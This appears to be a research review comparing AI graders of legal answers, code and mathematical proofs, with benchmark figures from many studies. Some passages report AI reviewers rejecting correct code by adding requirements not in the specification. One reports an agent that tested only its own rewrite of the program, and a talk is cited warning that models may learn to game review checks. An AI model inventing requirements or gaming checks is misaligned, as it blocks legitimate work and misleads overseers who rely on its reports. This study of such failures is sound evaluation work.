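The researchers trained the models by direct preference optimization. Training on general pairs about grounding raised Ministral-8B's accuracy by 8.3 points, to 67.6%, while training on the legal pairs alone raised it to only 61.9%. Length was part of the problem, because a grader could easily respond to it instead of the evidence. When the passages contained the answer, preferred answers averaged 94 tokens and rejected refusals 11; when they did not, preferred refusals averaged 12 tokens and rejected answers 104.

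Franzone and colleagues therefore had Ministral-8B rewrite the short responses. It expanded brief refusals into two or three sentences. Where refusing was the wrong choice, it replaced the refusal with a confident answer that ignored the passages. Training on these balanced pairs together with the general ones raised accuracy by 25.6 points to 84.9%.

That figure probably overstates the improvement in legal judgment. The researchers rewrote the test pairs with the same model they had used for the training pairs, so a trained grader could succeed partly by recognizing the style of the rewritten text. The rewriting also changed the task, because many pairs no longer offered a choice between answering and refusing.

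Tests on US law are a useful check because their questions had not gone through the same rewriting. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, training raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time. Afterwards, it correctly answered 61% of the questions whose answer was yes and 74% of those whose answer was no, so it had learned to distinguish the two.

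The gain on 117 bar exam questions was only 4.3 points, small enough to be due to chance. Two larger Qwen models gained less than 3 points on either test. The training can therefore carry over from Victorian to US law, but the evidence for a large effect comes from one model and one kind of question.

The two benchmarks' results are compatible because training had much more room to improve accuracy in Franzone and colleagues' study. Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to compare two answers, and it was right about three times in four before training. Franzone and colleagues' Ministral-8B started at 59.3%, measured with a method that never asked it for a judgment. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B in Huang and colleagues' own experiment also suggests that models that start out weaker have more to gain from training.

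The task was also narrower. A few thousand pairs can train a model to judge whether the passages support an answer, but 41 legal tasks each require their own standards. General reward models may also have learned the wrong preference about refusals. On a non-legal test of the same behaviour, a version of Skywork's reward model preferred the refusal in only 2% of the cases where the passages were insufficient. Franzone and colleagues did not test the largest general models, which might reward refusals appropriately if prompted to.

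### Marking an answer point by point

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) describe a method for identifying what is wrong with a legal answer, which choosing the better of two answers doesn't show. They developed it after interviewing four lawyers about how they review work. A general model splits an answer into "legal data points", each a self-contained piece of information, and checks them against the contract. It marks each point correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point the answer left out.

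In one example, the question was about the payment terms in a services contract. The grader divided the answer into three points and added a fourth:

| Point | Mark |
|---|---|
| Payment follows the schedule in the statement of services | Correct |
| The customer must pay an invoice within 45 days of receiving it | Correct |
| The order form may set different terms | Irrelevant |
| The supplier may suspend services if payment is late, unless there is a dispute | Missing |

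Let $C$, $E$, $R$ and $M$ be the numbers of correct, incorrect, irrelevant and missing points. The scores are then

$$\text{correctness} = \frac{C}{C+E}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{C}{C+R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{C+M},$$

and overall relevance is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In this example correctness is 2/2, or 1. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so relevance is also 0.67. A lawyer could reasonably object that the order form is relevant, because it can override the 45-day limit. If the grader marked that point as correct, relevance would rise to 0.86.

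Lawyers also disagree with each other when they grade legal answers. In a test on 150 answers, two legal experts gave the same correctness score 77% of the time when they marked each answer as a whole and 88% when they marked each point separately. Their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%. Dividing an answer into points makes it easier to agree on the facts, but not on what a client needs to know.

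With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader, the method's correctness scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.26 on the company's own contracts and 0.70 on a public set. When the same model scored the whole answer using a standard prompt, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.02. Of the 170 answers in the public set, 20 were deliberately faulty, which may have made errors easier to find. For relevance, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.35. The method is therefore better than the standard prompt but far from a replacement for a lawyer's review.

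Enguehard and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Claude Haiku, on expert-annotated answers from the company's contracts. Training on the kind of marks it had to give raised Haiku's agreement with the experts from about 0.45 to 0.82, above the 0.76 of the larger Sonnet without fine-tuning.

Despite the improvement, the fine-tuned Haiku had a serious weakness. It marked none of the 2,144 points as incorrect, while experts had marked 24. Sonnet marked 41, but these may not include the 24 that experts marked. Because experts marked so few points as incorrect, Haiku could agree with them most of the time while failing to identify false statements.

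Enguehard and colleagues propose letting the grader clear answers with perfect correctness and high relevance, so that lawyers review only the rest. They estimate that this would save up to half of the review time on the company's contracts. But if a grader never marks a point as incorrect, every answer with at least one correct point gets a perfect correctness score. Training with artificial errors made Haiku mark more points as incorrect but slightly reduced overall agreement. That tradeoff may suit a firm that mainly wants to catch mistakes.

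### Separate scores for law and language

Uğur, Göksu and colleagues (2026), in *Mecellem Models*, took another approach to showing why an answer is good or bad. Their Turkish legal grader, Muhakim, starts from Skywork's reward model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to judge answers. They trained it further to give five scores, for statute references, legal accuracy, case-law references, language and depth.

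The final score is a weighted sum,

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} g_i(x)\,r_i(x,y),$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score on quality $i$, and the weights $g_i$ depend only on the question and add up to 1. A question about a regulation can therefore put more weight on statute references, and one about precedent can put more on case law. A further training stage aims to stop Muhakim from rewarding length.

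Uğur and colleagues compared general Qwen3 models with versions they had trained on Turkish legal texts. The models answered 116 questions, given between 5 and 100 tokens of a reference text. The legal versions generally scored higher, especially when they saw little of the reference, although the larger general model scored slightly higher with 100 tokens.

This comparison shows how the grader can be used, but the result is only as reliable as Muhakim's scores. The same company developed the grader and the legal models, so the grader could favour those models if both were built around the same idea of good legal writing. Marks from Turkish lawyers on the same answers would be a stronger test of the grader and the models.

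### Official examiners and a general model

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) compared a general model's marks with those of an official examining committee in Poland. The exam is for candidates to join the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, and they must write a judgment in a practice case. Three models took the 2025 exam, and the committee marked their judgments. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, using the correct legal analysis and criteria taken from the committee's documents. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

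| Author of the judgment | Total from committee | Total from GPT-4o | Use of law, committee (of 30) | Use of law, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish open model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee gave no points to any text for its use of legal provisions. GPT-4o gave each text 28 of 30 points for its use of the law. The committee found that Claude had cited articles that don't exist and that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem. Bielik's judgment lacked signatures and was dated before the appeal it decided.

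The two sets of marks were much closer on language. The committee gave the texts 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, and GPT-4o gave each of them 8. GPT-4o seems to have taken competent legal prose as evidence of competent legal reasoning. The examiners were also impressed at first, and said of GPT-4.1's judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

GPT-4o graded badly in Poland even though it had the correct analysis, so a reference answer is not enough to make a weak grader reliable on long legal writing. Its accuracy also fell when Huang and colleagues gave it references for writing tasks. A benchmark of paired answers would have missed most of the failure in Poland. GPT-4o ranked Bielik last, as the committee did, and reversed only the other two models, so it would have been right on two of the three pairs even though it passed three judgments that the committee had failed.

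Karp and colleagues conclude that using models as legal examiners without human checks is premature and potentially hazardous. But they tested only one grader, GPT-4o, on three texts, which is a small basis for a general conclusion. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it trailed Claude Opus 4.7 by 12 points on Huang and colleagues' benchmark. The study included no specialist grader, so it can't show whether legal or judge training would have helped.

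*Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (2026) provides similar evidence, though from a single human marker. A member of the research team with legal training marked AI-written commentaries on German law without knowing which model had produced them. A model also marked the commentaries, and its marks differed substantially from the person's on most criteria. Their marks were closest on whether the citations supported the text, which a grader can check against the cited case.

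## Which models judge code best?

General-purpose models that reason at length before answering are the best judges of whether code works. The newest ones miss few bugs and mainly err by rejecting correct code. Extra training in judging has helped some small models, but two reasoning models trained this way did worse at judging code than the general models they were built from. Neither general models nor those trained to judge are good at predicting which of two suggestions a programmer will prefer.

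Code that works isn't always the code a developer wants. A function can return the right result every time and still be hard to read, or do far more than the developer asked. A computer can often check correctness, but preference depends on the person and the project.

### What running the code can settle

Programmers check code with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests are cheap to run, so researchers can label thousands of programs as correct or incorrect without paying an expert to read each one, whereas medicine and law have no equivalent to these tests.

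Passing a test shows only that a program works on that input, and some tests check almost nothing. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) examined the 230 Java problems in CoderEval, a benchmark built from open-source projects. On 20 problems, the benchmark's own solution failed the tests. An empty function passed on 9 others, and a function that only returned a default value, such as zero, passed on 17 more. The tests were therefore unreliable for a fifth of the problems.

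*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports a fault in the data from an earlier study of AI code review. The tests for one set of Python problems contained checks that never ran. All 533 programs labelled correct passed, and so did 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag ran the checks, every program labelled buggy failed, and so did 26 of those labelled correct.

Code can also fail a test without having a bug. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) checked 120 pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. In six pairs, the "buggy" design was functionally equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing and starting values. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that AI reviewers appeared to have missed.

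New code often has no tests, and running it may require installing the software it depends on. A grader that only reads the code avoids both problems.

### Reading code instead of running it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs of answers to competition programming problems. One answer in each pair was correct and the other was not. The benchmark has three tasks:

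- **Code generation:** choosing which of two programs solves the problem.
- **Code repair:** choosing which of two repairs fixes a faulty program, given its error message.
- **Test generation:** choosing which of two tests states the right output for its input.

The graders saw each pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 82.1% over the three tasks. Reasoning models, which write a long analysis before giving a verdict, did clearly better than other models. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored 65.6%, while Skywork-Critic-70B, which is almost nine times larger and tuned for judging but does not reason at length, scored 56.0%.

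RM-R1 is a reasoning model trained to judge, but its larger version scored 62.6%, well below two general reasoning models of the same size, Qwen3-32B (72.4%) and QwQ-32B (76.4%). Jiang and colleagues also tested RM-R1's base models and two models that other developers had trained from the smaller base to solve problems.

| Model | Further training | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
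|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None (base) | 64.2% | 69.0% | 61.0% | 64.7% |
| RM-R1-14B | Judging | 65.5% | 67.8% | 56.0% | 63.1% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Writing code | 65.9% | 68.5% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | Mathematics, then code | 72.9% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 73.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None (base) | 67.1% | 69.6% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| RM-R1-32B | Judging | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |

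Judge training lowered the average by 1.6 points for the smaller model and 5.1 for the larger. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little code and focused on general preferences. Differences in the prompts also weaken the comparison. General models were told to write their own solution before comparing the two answers, while judge-tuned models used their developers' prompts. RM-R1 might have done better if it had solved the problem first.

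Learning to solve problems raised AceReason's score by 9.2 points but DeepCoder's by only 1.3. In law and medicine, by contrast, domain-tuned models graded no better than general ones. Checking a program may require much the same reasoning as writing one, whereas a model can recite a statute without being able to assess an argument about it. But specializing in code was not enough by itself, since AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model trained on pairs of good and bad programs, scored only 55.3%.

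Even good graders struggled with code written by a strong model. In another test, a grader had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one among five attempts at the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 82% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but only 42% of the time when it had written them itself. Claude 4 Sonnet also did much worse on Gemini's programs (44%) than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's (73%), so the gap can't be due only to a model missing its own mistakes. The errors that remain in a strong model's code are probably harder for any grader to find.

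All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are a better guide to which kinds of training help than to how well current models judge code.

### Small judges trained on test results

Training judges worked better when the labels came from tests instead of general preferences. In *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had five small models write Java functions and ran tests to label each function correct or incorrect. They then fine-tuned four small models as judges on 19,484 of these functions.

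In matched comparisons on new problems, agreement with the test results (kappa) rose from 0.35 to 0.57 for Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, from 0.20 to 0.46 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.10 to 0.49 for Gemma 3 4B. The much larger GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.54 with only a prompt. As in law, the models that started out weakest gained the most.

The improvement came from stricter judging. Llama passed 48% of the incorrect functions before training and 8% afterwards. Its kappa implies that it also rejected about half of the correct ones. About 70% of the training examples were incorrect, which may have taught the models to reject by default. The training and test problems came from the same benchmarks, and the same five models wrote the answers to both, so the judges might do worse on other code.

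A strict judge can still be useful for choosing among several attempts, because it needs to recognize only one good solution. Crupi and colleagues had each small model write up to ten solutions and let the judges pick. For four of the five models, this gave better results than a single attempt by the largest model in the same family. The hardware for a small model to write code and a small model to judge it cost about $1,000, compared with $17,000 for a model of around 30 billion parameters.

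### Why graders reject correct code

Over-rejection also affects large general models. Mahmud tested whether they could review hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, without simulating them. Without the six faulty pairs, the benchmark had 114 correct designs and 114 buggy ones. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by AI models. Eleven general-purpose models reviewed the designs one at a time. Mahmud tested one of them, Claude Haiku 5.5, with and without extended reasoning, which made 12 reviewers.

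Eleven of the 12 models missed no more than 3.5% of the bugs, while Llama 3.3 70B missed 26%. The models differed more in how many correct designs they rejected, from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5, without extended reasoning, each missed 3.5% of bugs, but GPT-5.4 also rejected 29% of correct designs. If 10 of every 100 designs contained a bug, either model would catch nearly all 10, but an engineer would have to check about 36 rejected designs with GPT-5.4 and about 11 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Engineers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore the model's warnings, including the correct ones.

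Mahmud identified three common causes of false rejections: reviewers misapplied Verilog's rules, added requirements that were not in the specification, or treated legal features of a newer version of the language as errors. Some reviewers also contradicted themselves. For example, Gemma 4 passed one design and then wrote, correctly, that the design computed the wrong function.

Asking for the reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem. This change raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 8 points on average, and by 11 to 16 points when they were also told to trace the circuit step by step. Telling them to trace the circuit but still give the verdict first made their answers three times longer but no more accurate, because they rarely changed a verdict they had already given.

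Testing the reviewers only on artificial bugs would have made them look more reliable. On 42 designs that had both kinds, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 that a program had created by changing a single operator or value. The real bugs were in AI-written code that was meant to look right, which may make them harder to see.

Some apparent false rejections are mistakes in the benchmark. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found that models rejected many correct programs, and rejected even more when asked to explain the fault and propose a fix. Farrag repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models, then checked the labels, first with stronger tests and then by comparing disputed programs with their written requirements. In the second check, Farrag found defects in 79 programs that were labeled correct and had passed the stronger tests.

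| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, labels checked against requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The newer models may be better reviewers, but the drop from the first row to the second could also be due to changes in settings and prompts. The last row shows that many of the remaining "false" rejections were correct. The true rates may be somewhat higher than those in that row, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. The newer models accepted only about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt.

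Asking for a fix raised false rejections slightly, but it gave developers something they could check. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It showed that the inputs 35 and 21 would make the function call itself forever, and supplied a fix that passed the tests. When reviewers correctly rejected a program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests. When they rejected a program labelled correct, 17.5% of their fixes failed the tests or did not run.

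A reviewer that can run code does not necessarily use that ability well. Farrag also tested OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, on 300 programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, or 18%, compared with an average of 9% for the six models without tools. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it ran only its own rewritten version of the program. Running the rewrite can show that it works, but not that the original was wrong.

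### What developers prefer

Mittal and colleagues tested whether graders could predict programmers' choices in three settings, with about 500 choices in each. In code completion, the programmer inserts one of two suggestions while typing. In code editing, the programmer selects some code, describes a change and chooses between two results. In chat, the programmer asks a question and picks the better reply.

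The 13 graders were seven general models, four judge-tuned models and two reward models. The specialists were trained to judge many subjects, not code in particular, so the study can't show whether a judge trained on programmers' choices would do better.

The table shows nine of the graders. The first figure is accuracy on the pairs where the grader made the same choice in both orders. The figure in brackets is accuracy over all pairs, where a changed choice appears to count as wrong.

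| Grader | Kind | Completion | Editing | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 68% (56%) | 54% (39%) | 65% (52%) |
| GPT-5 | General | 63% (54%) | 53% (41%) | 62% (52%) |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 62% (51%) | 54% (42%) | 66% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 62% (46%) | 52% (32%) | 67% (28%) |
| Skywork Critic 70B | Judge-tuned | 63% (49%) | 56% (32%) | 62% (52%) |
| Selene 1 70B | Judge-tuned | 62% (46%) | 54% (30%) | 67% (24%) |
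| Selene 1 Mini 8B | Judge-tuned | 59% (38%) | 52% (32%) | 64% (19%) |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Judge-tuned | 54% (30%) | 52% (26%) | 59% (25%) |
| GRM-Gemma 2B | Reward model | 61% (61%) | 46% (46%) | 53% (53%) |

Mittal and colleagues report that the best grader in each setting was only 6 to 18 points better than guessing. This margin overstates the graders' performance because it does not account for pairs on which a grader's choice changed when the order was reversed. In chat, Selene 1 70B had the highest first figure in the table, but it made the same choice in both orders on only about 36% of pairs.

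The judge-tuned models were generally more sensitive to order. The gap between their two figures ranged from 10 to 45 points, compared with 8 to 24 for most general models. Judge training may not be the cause, since Llama 3.1 70B had no such training and still had a 39-point gap in chat. Skywork Critic, which was built from Llama 3.1 70B, made the same choice in both orders about 83% of the time in chat, compared with 42% for Llama. But Skywork Critic's consistent choices were right less often than Llama's. Its training seems to have made it more consistent without bringing it closer to programmers' preferences.

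Some of the disagreement may be unavoidable. On a sample of 30 examples, the majority view of human annotators matched the original programmer's choice 83% of the time for completion, 67% for editing and 70% for chat. These figures are higher than the graders', but the sample is too small to show by how much.

To find out what the graders valued, Mittal and colleagues drew up a list of qualities, such as clarity and error handling. A language model marked which answer in each pair was better on each quality. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the programmers' choices and another to each grader's:

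$$P(\text{choose B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i s_i\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if answer B is better on quality $i$, −1 if answer A is better and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\beta_i$ shows how strongly that quality affects the choice. If a grader's weight is higher than the programmers', the grader values that quality too much.

Eight weights differed significantly between graders and programmers. Graders gave too little weight to clarity in both code completions and edits, and too much to whether the logic was right in completions. In chat, they gave too much weight to explanations and too little to details specific to the programmer's problem. In one completion task, the programmer chose a version that spelled out the starting case, while five of the eight graders with consistent choices preferred a shorter version that left it implicit.

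Graders do better when quality varies more widely. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score code completions for relevance and helpfulness. On 450 completions chosen to cover a range of scores, its scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of three human annotators' scores. Telling good completions from bad ones is easier than predicting which of two reasonable suggestions a particular programmer will take. The annotators were also not the people who would use the code.

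### From CriticGPT to automated code review

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early attempt to train a specialist for finding faults in code. It wrote comments on ChatGPT's answers instead of giving a score. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it from a GPT-4 model:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They were asked to check that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts.
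2. They compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it.
3. A reward model learned to predict these ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when nobody had told them where the bug was.

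CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues note that better human reviewers surely exist, and that the contractors sometimes didn't know a particular programming library.

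Specialized training clearly helped in this case. CriticGPT found more of the naturally occurring bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT that came from the same starting model and had a similar amount of training. The team estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much initial training to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT.

CriticGPT also invented bugs, and did so much more often than people. Longer critiques found more real faults but contained more false ones. To control this tradeoff, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

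$$r(c) + \lambda\, n(c),$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score for critique $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of passages it criticizes, and $\lambda$ sets how much to favour longer critiques. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the resulting critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own.

By 2025, OpenAI was using an AI code reviewer in its everyday work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) presents automated review as a response to AI models writing more code than people can check thoroughly. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI trained the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it found fewer bugs. The reviewer can run code and search the whole project. OpenAI's programmers changed their code in response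 to 52.7% of its comments.

In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the reviewer examined every proposed code change inside OpenAI and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. It also did far better when it could see the whole project than when it saw only the changed lines. These figures suggest its comments are useful, but they are weak evidence about the bugs it misses, since developers can react only to the comments it makes. The same Codex model writes and reviews code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on it too much and that models may learn to game its checks.

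A software agent's work is harder to verify than a short function because the agent may change many files and the request may be vague. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from the Qwen team, argues that checking whether an agent's code does what the user intended is now harder than producing the code. Tests only partly solve the problem. Farrag cites research showing that many agent-written changes pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, but behave differently from the reference solution.

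Good tests can still make a grader much more reliable. In another study that Farrag describes, five of six AI reviewers rejected fewer acceptable changes when they saw the official test results, and two then judged every change correctly. A team reviewing new code rarely has tests that good, because its existing tests may not cover what the agent just added.

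## Which models check mathematical proofs best?

General-purpose models that reason at length before giving a verdict do best in most tests of proof checking. Small models can come close when trained on labelled steps or experts' verdicts, but training a model to solve mathematics problems does not by itself make it a better checker. Some cheap models now match expensive ones at deciding whether a proof passes. Even the best graders accept many flawed proofs.

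### One flawed step

Suppose a model has to find the largest whole number that divides $n^3 - n$ for every whole number $n$. It answers in four steps:

1. $n^3 - n = (n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$, which is a product of three consecutive numbers.
2. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, so the product is too.
3. The numbers $n-1$ and $n+1$ are both even, so the product is also a multiple of 2.
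4. The product is therefore always a multiple of 6. When $n = 2$ it equals 6, so the answer is 6.

The answer is right, but step 3 is false whenever $n$ is even. For example, if $n$ is 4, its neighbours are 3 and 5, which are both odd. The proof is easy to repair, because when $n$ is even, $n$ itself provides the factor of 2.

A final-answer check compares the solution's answer, 6, with the reference answer and passes the solution because they match. A process reward model scores each step, perhaps 0.98, 0.97, 0.08 and 0.60, which flags step 3 without explaining the error. A written critique identifies step 3 as wrong and gives $n = 4$ as a counterexample. The critique takes longer to produce, but a person can confirm the counterexample in seconds.

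Solutions to hard problems often contain wrong steps even when the final answer is right. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 solutions that 12 open models had written to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% had a faulty step in the easiest problem set and 51.8% in the hardest. Stronger models had the same problem a year later. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right final answer about equally often on a set of competition problems, but only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof, a far smaller share than Gemini's.

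ProcessBench, released in December 2024, tests whether a grader can identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. It ignores later steps because whether they are correct is debatable. If a solution wrongly finds that $x$ is 2, the algebra that follows may be valid and still not lead to the right answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because no three out of five annotators agreed on them, so the benchmark leaves out many of the hardest cases.

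Its F1 score differs from the one used in HealthBench. Let $a_e$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names the right step, and $a_c$ the share of sound solutions that it passes. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}.$$

A grader that passes every solution scores 0 out of 100. One that passes 90% of sound solutions but finds the error in only 30% of flawed ones scores 45.

### Solving and checking

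Alibaba's Qwen team, which built ProcessBench, had also released general, mathematical and code versions of its Qwen2.5 models, allowing a nearly matched comparison. The table shows each model's average F1 over the benchmark's four sets when given only a prompt.

| Parameters | General | Tuned for mathematics | Tuned for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32.6 | 19.9 | 6.7 |
| 14 billion | 52.2 | | 37.8 |
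| 32 billion | 49.3 | | 56.1 |
| 72 billion | 61.2 | 45.5 | |

At 72 billion parameters, the mathematical model scored almost 16 points below the general one, entirely because it did worse on flawed solutions. Averaged over the four sets, it identified the faulty step in 31% of flawed solutions, compared with 46% for the general model. It did slightly better on sound solutions, accepting 96% of them, compared with the general model's 93%. It evidently could follow the task and the required format, but it usually missed the error.

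Training on good solutions may teach a model to continue an argument rather than doubt it. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two versions probably also differed in how much practice they had following unusual instructions. The code version beat the general model at 32 billion parameters, so training in a technical field doesn't always hurt performance.

Reasoning at length helped more than specializing in any field. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, scored 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. One solution in the benchmark relied on the false rule that $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$. QwQ tested the rule at 30°, got opposite signs on the two sides, and correctly identified the step containing the error.

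### Labels for process reward models

Most of the first process reward models scored between 26 and 42 on ProcessBench, below a good general model with a prompt. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the problem to the models' training labels.

A process reward model needs a label for every step, and experts are too slow to supply millions. Many developers used Monte Carlo estimation instead. They gave a model the solution up to step $t$, had it finish the solution $K$ times, and counted how often it reached the reference answer:

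$$\hat{p}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{completion } k \text{ reaches the reference answer}\big].$$

Zhang and colleagues used eight completions and labelled a step correct if any of them succeeded. But $\hat{p}_t$ measures whether a model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is true. In the example above, almost every completion after step 3 would arrive at 6, so the false step would get the label "correct". On a hard problem, a sound step may get the label "wrong" because the model can't finish the solution.

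They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources and compared the results on ProcessBench:

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| A general model, Qwen2.5-72B | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| People (the PRM800K dataset) | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels did best, even though it used less than a third of the data. Those labels covered only one set of moderately difficult problems, but the model also did best on the Olympiad-level problems.

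Developers had missed this because they usually tested a process reward model by having it pick the best of eight solutions and checking only the final answer. This test doesn't penalize a model for accepting bad steps if the final answer is correct, and the model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored slightly higher on it than the one trained on human labels, 65.9% to 64.9%.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the examples on which Monte Carlo estimation and the general model agreed about where the first error was, which removed about 60% of the data in their trial. The 7-billion-parameter process reward model they built this way scored 73.5, and a 72-billion one scored 78.3. The Qwen2.5-Math models they started from, in the same two sizes, scored only 19.9 and 45.5 when prompted to act as critics. Training to judge steps therefore helped these models far more than their training in mathematics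 had. The smaller reward model even outscored Qwen2.5-72B, the general model that had helped label its data.

The 7-billion-parameter model was still 14 points behind o1-mini. The comparison is not matched, because OpenAI has not published o1-mini's size, and o1-mini writes out long reasoning while a process reward model only scores each step. A developer who needs to score millions of training solutions may accept the lower accuracy. But the smaller model often misses the same errors that a final-answer check misses. When the answer was right but a step was wrong, it found the bad step only 54% of the time on average.

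### Whole proofs

Many Olympiad and university problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges to mark 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. All the judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. When two of them marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, then $(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$, so $p$ is about 5%. Few panels in medicine or law are nearly this reliable, so when a grader disagrees with these judges, the mistake is much more likely to be the grader's.

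The researchers used the judges' verdicts to train R1-Qwen3-8B, a small general reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on 292 proofs of problems that were not in the training data.

| Grader | One verdict | Majority of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B (the trained model) | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B (its base) | 70.7% | 71.3% |
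| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so a grader that failed every proof would score about 64%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, scored below that baseline, and the small model started only 7 points above it. Training raised the small model's accuracy by 13 points on single verdicts and by 17 on majority verdicts, where it tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is among the clearest successes for a specialist grader in any field. However, the test proofs came from the same mix of competitions and AI models as the training proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the trained model did less well on other data, though it still beat its base model.

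Three of the four models that graded their own proofs were less accurate on them than on other models' proofs. For o3, accuracy on its own proofs fell to 76.9%. An unreliable grader can still help choose among several attempts, especially if it compares them with each other. When o4-mini wrote several proofs for each hard problem and chose one by grading them individually, the share of problems for which the chosen proof was correct rose from 26% to 36%. When it compared the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, the share reached 47%.

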